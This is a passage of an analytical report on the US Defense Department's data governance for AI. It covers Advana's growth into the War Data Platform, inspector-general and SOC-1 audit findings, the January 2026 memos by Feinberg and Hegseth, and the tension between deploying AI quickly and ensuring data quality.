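Much of the argument so far assumes that the department trains its own models. It can now start from general-purpose models that companies have trained on enormous amounts of text and images, and for many tasks these need few or no military examples. CSIS judged in 2023 that such methods reduced the need for labelled data but did not remove it, and the models have improved a great deal since.

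Benjamin Jensen, who leads the Futures Lab at CSIS, replied to this line of thought in August 2026. In DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), he said that every use of AI depends on usable data that people have properly tagged and evaluated. Without it, he argued, the Pentagon falls back on poorly structured local datasets and on models whose developers have rarely tested the training data against national security uses. He added that generative models often do badly on warfare because so little of their training data concerns it. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the point about testing follows from the arithmetic of labels, whoever trained the model.

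A pretrained model also needs current information. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for this method, tests models with current passages, outdated ones, both or neither. All the models did fairly well with current passages alone. Adding outdated passages substantially reduced their accuracy and increased harmful answers. Outdated passages alone were riskier than none, because they misled models that tended to show uncertainty when given no passages.

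The benchmark does not test military decisions, and newer models may be better at detecting outdated passages. But if the only passage available is outdated and undated, even an excellent model has little chance of detecting the problem. The objection therefore holds against the claim that the department needs vast training sets of its own for every task, but it does not remove the need for dated reference material and trustworthy test data.

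A second criticism is that people find bad data faster by using it than by writing rules about it. The 160th found its wrong codes by analysing them. CSIS also describes two volunteer engineers in Ukraine who took only weeks to build software that finds camouflaged targets, improving it with soldiers on the ground. The Pentagon accepted much of this criticism in its 2023 strategy, proposing to improve data quality "through use" and to manage risk by continuous deployment.

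This is a good reason not to wait for perfect data, and it fits what Spirk did in office. But users find only the errors they can recognise, and they find some of them too late. A wrong engine prediction may lead to an unnecessary inspection, whereas acting on old data at Minab killed people in a school. Learning through use therefore suits maintenance and planning much better than selecting targets, where someone should check the data first. Governance also has to give users a way to report errors and make someone responsible for correcting them.

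Accurate data can also serve an unlawful or unwise purpose. A government could use flawless records to track its critics, and Spirk objected to China's use of data on its citizens. In a milder example of misdirected effort from CSIS, a factory that can make only ten engines a month will not produce more cars if an AI system triples its output of wheels. Data governance can only partly address these problems. Stewards can restrict how people use a dataset, and the principle on data ethics gives them grounds to do so, but the choice of purpose belongs to commanders, lawyers and elected officials.

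Under the 2020 strategy, the department was to share data broadly by default, restricting it only where law, department-wide policy, security, privacy or ethics required. Wide sharing carries a risk because records that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Fuel orders, flight schedules and leave rosters, for example, might together reveal a coming operation. The strategy made data stewards responsible for regularly reviewing classification rules for this risk. It also called for detailed control over who could see what data, and for audits of every use. It allowed only "protected visibility" for AI training data, since a rival who obtained the data or the models would gain an advantage.

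These controls reduce the risk but also limit the benefits of sharing. Every restriction reduces the number of people who could notice a mistake. For example, a tester without clearance cannot check the labels on a secret image. One senior executive told CSIS that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements took up more of their time than anything else. The department can ease the conflict by letting many people see that a dataset exists, how old it is and who is responsible for it, while letting far fewer open it.

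## Was the data foundation built, and did military AI wait for it?

Advana, the department's central data platform, is the best test of whether the department built the foundation Spirk wanted. He made it the hub of the planned data catalog, and Hicks assigned it in a 2021 memorandum to supply senior leaders with a "single source of truth". The department connected a very large amount of data to it, but outside reviewers have found much less evidence that anyone checks that data. The department never held AI back in the meantime.

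### From accounting tool to data hub

Advana began in the Pentagon comptroller's office, which runs the department's budget and accounts. Staff there had to pull figures from thousands of business systems that could not exchange data, according to DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. In December 2017 Congress required the department to build a repository for such data. By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 million gigabytes from at least 55 organisations, the DoW Inspector General reported.

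Data reaches Advana through cloud services, file transfers and even email. Users build most of the connections themselves, by writing short programs on the platform that fetch data from a source system. More than 10,000 people can manage connections. This helps explain how Advana grew so fast, but it also means the care taken over each connection depends on whoever wrote it.

When Spirk arrived in 2020, people assumed he would build a competitor to Advana or take it over. He told the Defense Writers Group that he "saw no need to", because the platform was promising and could grow well beyond accounting. He also thought it should stay with the comptroller for the time being, since the department's financial audit depended on it. The decision was sensible because a rival platform would have divided the data again, the problem the department had hired him to solve.

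In January 2022 Spirk offered three pieces of evidence that Advana was working. It had 45,000 active users, "not just visitors". Live data had replaced PowerPoint slides in the meetings where the deputy secretary and other leaders run the department. Advana had also supplied the readiness data for the Northern Command exercise, in which staff chose a response in minutes instead of hours or days.

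This evidence shows use and speed, not accuracy. The exercise ended in a notional interception, so nobody learned whether the response would have worked. The inspector general's auditors later asked senior leaders' staff how the leaders used Advana's non-financial data, and the staff could identify only limited examples of routine use. The auditors asked several years after Spirk spoke, so their finding does not contradict him, but either the habit he described had faded or it was never as widespread as he made it sound.

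### Teams for the combatant commands

Hicks's AI and Data Accelerator, an initiative to put Advana and Maven into the 11 combatant commands, began in June 2021. Each command was to have five specialists (one civilian official and four contractors) who would stay there. When Spirk described the initiative on 5 January 2022, his deputy had visited eight of the commands and the teams had been arriving for only about 60 days.

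Spirk therefore had few results to report. His best example came from US European Command. Its acting chief data officer had told Spirk that he could not have prepared for a potential crisis without the team and the platforms. Spirk would not give details, but the moderator assumed he meant Ukraine, which Russia invaded seven weeks later.

Two years later the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Michael Bloomberg, assessed the wider programme in *Building a DoD Data Economy*, published in January 2024. The board's members and staff spoke to almost 100 data leaders in 90 days. They counted the accelerator among the "important efforts" that the CDAO had started. They also found that the services and commands were "haphazardly" hiring and placing their data leaders, and that the data decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale", and blamed unfocused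 implementation.

The Board considered access the central obstacle. People depended too much on personal connections to get data, and one person told the Board, "I wish our systems would talk to each other". This was more than two and a half years after Hicks ordered open interfaces.

Part of the trouble was that contractors often lose revenue when they open their systems to competitors, and the department rarely rewarded openness in its contracts. The Board proposed that Congress require terms on data rights and interoperability in every vendor agreement. It also concluded that the department "does not need more data strategies" and should carry out the ones it had. Because the Board relied on interviews, it could show that the frustration was common but not how much of the department's data was inaccessible.

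### What the auditors found

Advana's financial data has had the most scrutiny. Each year an outside accountant conducts a SOC-1 examination of the platform's controls, the checks and permissions meant to keep that data reliable. A senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop that the fiscal 2025 result was adverse. The department did not release the accountant's findings. It also left Advana out of its annual financial report for the first time since the platform began. The official attributed the omission to new reporting rules and a wish to be concise.

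The DoW Inspector General's audit of May 2026 covered non-financial data, such as data on logistics and readiness. Between July 2024 and November 2025, the auditors assessed 20 controls on data from the 387 non-financial systems connected to Advana. They assessed 16 of the controls across the whole platform. For the other four, they examined three systems closely, chosen partly for their number of records and how often people used them.

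Fifteen of the controls were effective, which sounds respectable. But ten of those 15 only require an organisation to have written policies and procedures. The five that failed cover managing accounts, making agreements with source systems, validating data, reporting errors, and handling and retaining information. Apart from the missing validation checks and error notices, the auditors found that:

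- the CDAO had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems, so nobody had recorded who was responsible for what;
- the access forms of 26 out of 29 privileged users, who can change how the platform processes data, did not support their access, and 14 of the forms were for contractors whose access dates had passed;
- the CDAO did not regularly review whether ordinary users still needed their accounts.

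Officials told the auditors that they were short of staff and had not thought the standards applied to every source system. The auditors did not test the data's accuracy, so the audit gives no error rate. The results from three systems cannot be generalized to the other 384, although the finding on agreements covers all of them.

The inspector general made 12 recommendations. The CDAO had by then moved under the department's research and engineering office, which replied on its behalf. The office agreed with seven recommendations and rejected at least four. The inspector general accepted only two of the replies and left the other ten recommendations unresolved.

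The CDAO refused to run general validation checks or to post a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. It argued that "every major DoW data source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data" and that Advana's purpose is to provide tools and connections, not finished datasets. In its view, data stewards should supply the quality rules for each source, and the users who build a connection should apply them.

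The reply is partly reasonable, since a central team cannot know the plausible range of every number in hundreds of systems, and the 2020 strategy also left quality to people closer to the data. But it is hard to reconcile with a "single source of truth", or with the "single repository of truth" that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, was still promising in June 2026. The refusal to add a banner is the hardest part to defend, because a warning would take little effort and a new user cannot know what the CDAO knows about the sources.

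In September 2026 the Department of War announced a clean SOC-1 opinion on the platform, by then renamed the War Data Platform, for 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. This was an improvement on the adverse result, but it does not resolve the inspector general's complaints. The opinion concerns internal controls over financial reporting, and only 50 of the 437 systems in the inspector general's count were financial.

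It does not show that the data is fit for AI either. Even with good controls, the mechanic's mistyped flight hours would pass through uncorrected, and an accountant has no reason to check whether a set of images suits a model.

The CDAO runs general validation checks only on financial data, probably because accountants examine that data every year and a bad result is embarrassing. The data that AI systems use has no equivalent annual examination.

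### The orders of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the department's leaders issued two memos that changed the programme. In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg split Advana into three parts. The War Data Platform would give AI agents and other software standard access to data. Advana for Financial Management would work towards a clean audit of the whole department for fiscal 2028. A third team would move Advana's remaining applications to the new platform or close them.

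Feinberg's reason was that six years of growth had made Advana too complex. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, called it a "victim of its own success" in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Feinberg did ask for quality assurance of financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data, but he said this was for the audit.

The other memo was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Hegseth ordered the CDAO to enforce the data decrees and gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over their current data catalogs. Anyone who refused a CDAO request for data had to justify the refusal within seven days. The CDAO could also direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, whereas Spirk had only been able to help settle disputes over access. Hegseth's orders provided much of the enforcement on data access that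 the decrees had lacked.

Hegseth also required the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend.

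Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI". Under the memo, the department should avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers' usage policies limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". He did not mention the five ethical principles of 2020, although he told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his memo.

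Hegseth stressed access to data rather than its quality, which had been Spirk's emphasis. He wrote that the department's data advantage was "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it", and he asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of data quality. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since the decrees Spirk championed are also mostly about access.

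They differ more on testing, which was central to Spirk's safeguard against failing models. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the processes from which he wanted "blockers" removed. Thirty days is too short to collect and label a large new set of test data, so testers can meet that schedule only if they already have current, trustworthy test sets. Replacing models faster therefore increases the department's need for the data work Spirk described.

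The deadline for the catalogs passed in February. In the strategy it cleared for publication in April, the Department of the Air Force said it still lacked a self-service data catalog and could not measure how ready its data was. It also warned that people made poor decisions because they favored attractive displays over the quality of the underlying data.

### The case for speed

The department had good reasons not to make AI wait for good data. It published a strategy for sharing data across its networks in 2003, but the Defense Innovation Board was still hearing about disconnected systems two decades later. Requiring good data first would have kept the department from using AI for all that time, and would not by itself have made anyone correct the data.

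Officials also say the platform has worked well in war. Stanley told a conference in June 2026 that during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, his office connected "dozens of new feeds in real time" as commanders asked for them, DefenseScoop reported. New feeds can improve data quality as well as access, because timeliness is part of quality. A commander looking for a moving missile launcher will usually do better with a slightly faulty feed from today than with a perfect one from last month.

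However, Stanley runs the office responsible for the platform, and he gave no figures for the feeds' accuracy or their effect on decisions. The strike on the school in Minab took place in the same campaign. This does not show that the War Data Platform carried the outdated information, but adding new feeds quickly does not remove old entries from a targeting database.

Critics have also questioned whether the money will produce a better platform. In 2021, Booz Allen Hamilton won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand Advana. The department later planned to spend up to $15 billion on follow-on contracts with several companies, but cancelled the draft request for bids in 2025. In June 2026, the government chose Accenture Federal Services to integrate the War Data Platform, for up to $821 million over five years.

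An anonymous former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the department had renamed a broken programme and hired "the same type of firm" to run it. The official objected especially to a cost-plus arrangement, which pays a company's costs plus a fee and so gives it less reason to be efficient. At least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture Federal Services. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked why this contract would succeed where others had fallen short.

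The Pentagon replied that more than 50 companies had been eligible to compete and that it would move to fixed prices after a first year of mixed pricing. It also said it had designed the order to deliver measurable results within six months. That period ends in late December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the critics are right.

AI spread regardless. The department's portal for generative AI, GenAI.mil, opened with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth wanted it to reach all three million civilian and military staff. The department added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Feinberg had meanwhile directed that Maven become a program of record, a formal programme with an established place in the budget.

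Even the chief data officer's job has moved away from the governance duties Spirk took on in 2020. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push*, the department says the job is now to execute AI projects with leading AI companies and "secure critical data access" for them. But Spirk's argument still has supporters inside the office. Mapes said in May that none of its AI capabilities would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

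### The position in December 2026

The comptroller, Jules Hurst, has decided not to wait for the source systems to be modernised either. The department has failed to get a clean audit eight times. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, quotes him as saying that nobody could modernise all the systems within two years. His staff instead copy data from 70 critical systems into the War Data Platform and reconcile it there, partly with AI.

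This may well be the only way to meet the 2028 deadline. But an error that staff correct only in the platform remains in the source system, where it can mislead anyone who uses that system directly. Hurst still wants to repair the weak controls, but over the long term.

It has also become harder to tell who is in charge. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its website now names only two leaders, and the Pentagon would not say who directs Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The lack of named leaders matters more than the rebrand because data governance depends on people knowing who is responsible.

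The Marine Corps, by contrast, divided its data into 26 domains on 2 December and named a senior officer for each, who must appoint stewards to track the data's availability, quality and delay (Harper, 2026, *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*). This is close to the approach in the 2020 strategy. The Army's data operations centre, which opened in April, is still a pilot, which the Army has extended by a year (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*).

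The services disagree on how much to centralize their data. The Marines will centralize theirs through the War Data Platform and a Navy system, and will require a waiver to connect other software directly to an authoritative source. The Air Force wants each part of the service to manage its own data, and complains that central platforms often provide incomplete feeds. A department-wide strategy could settle the matter. The Air Force listed one as "pending" in April 2026, but in early December there was still no sign that it had been published.
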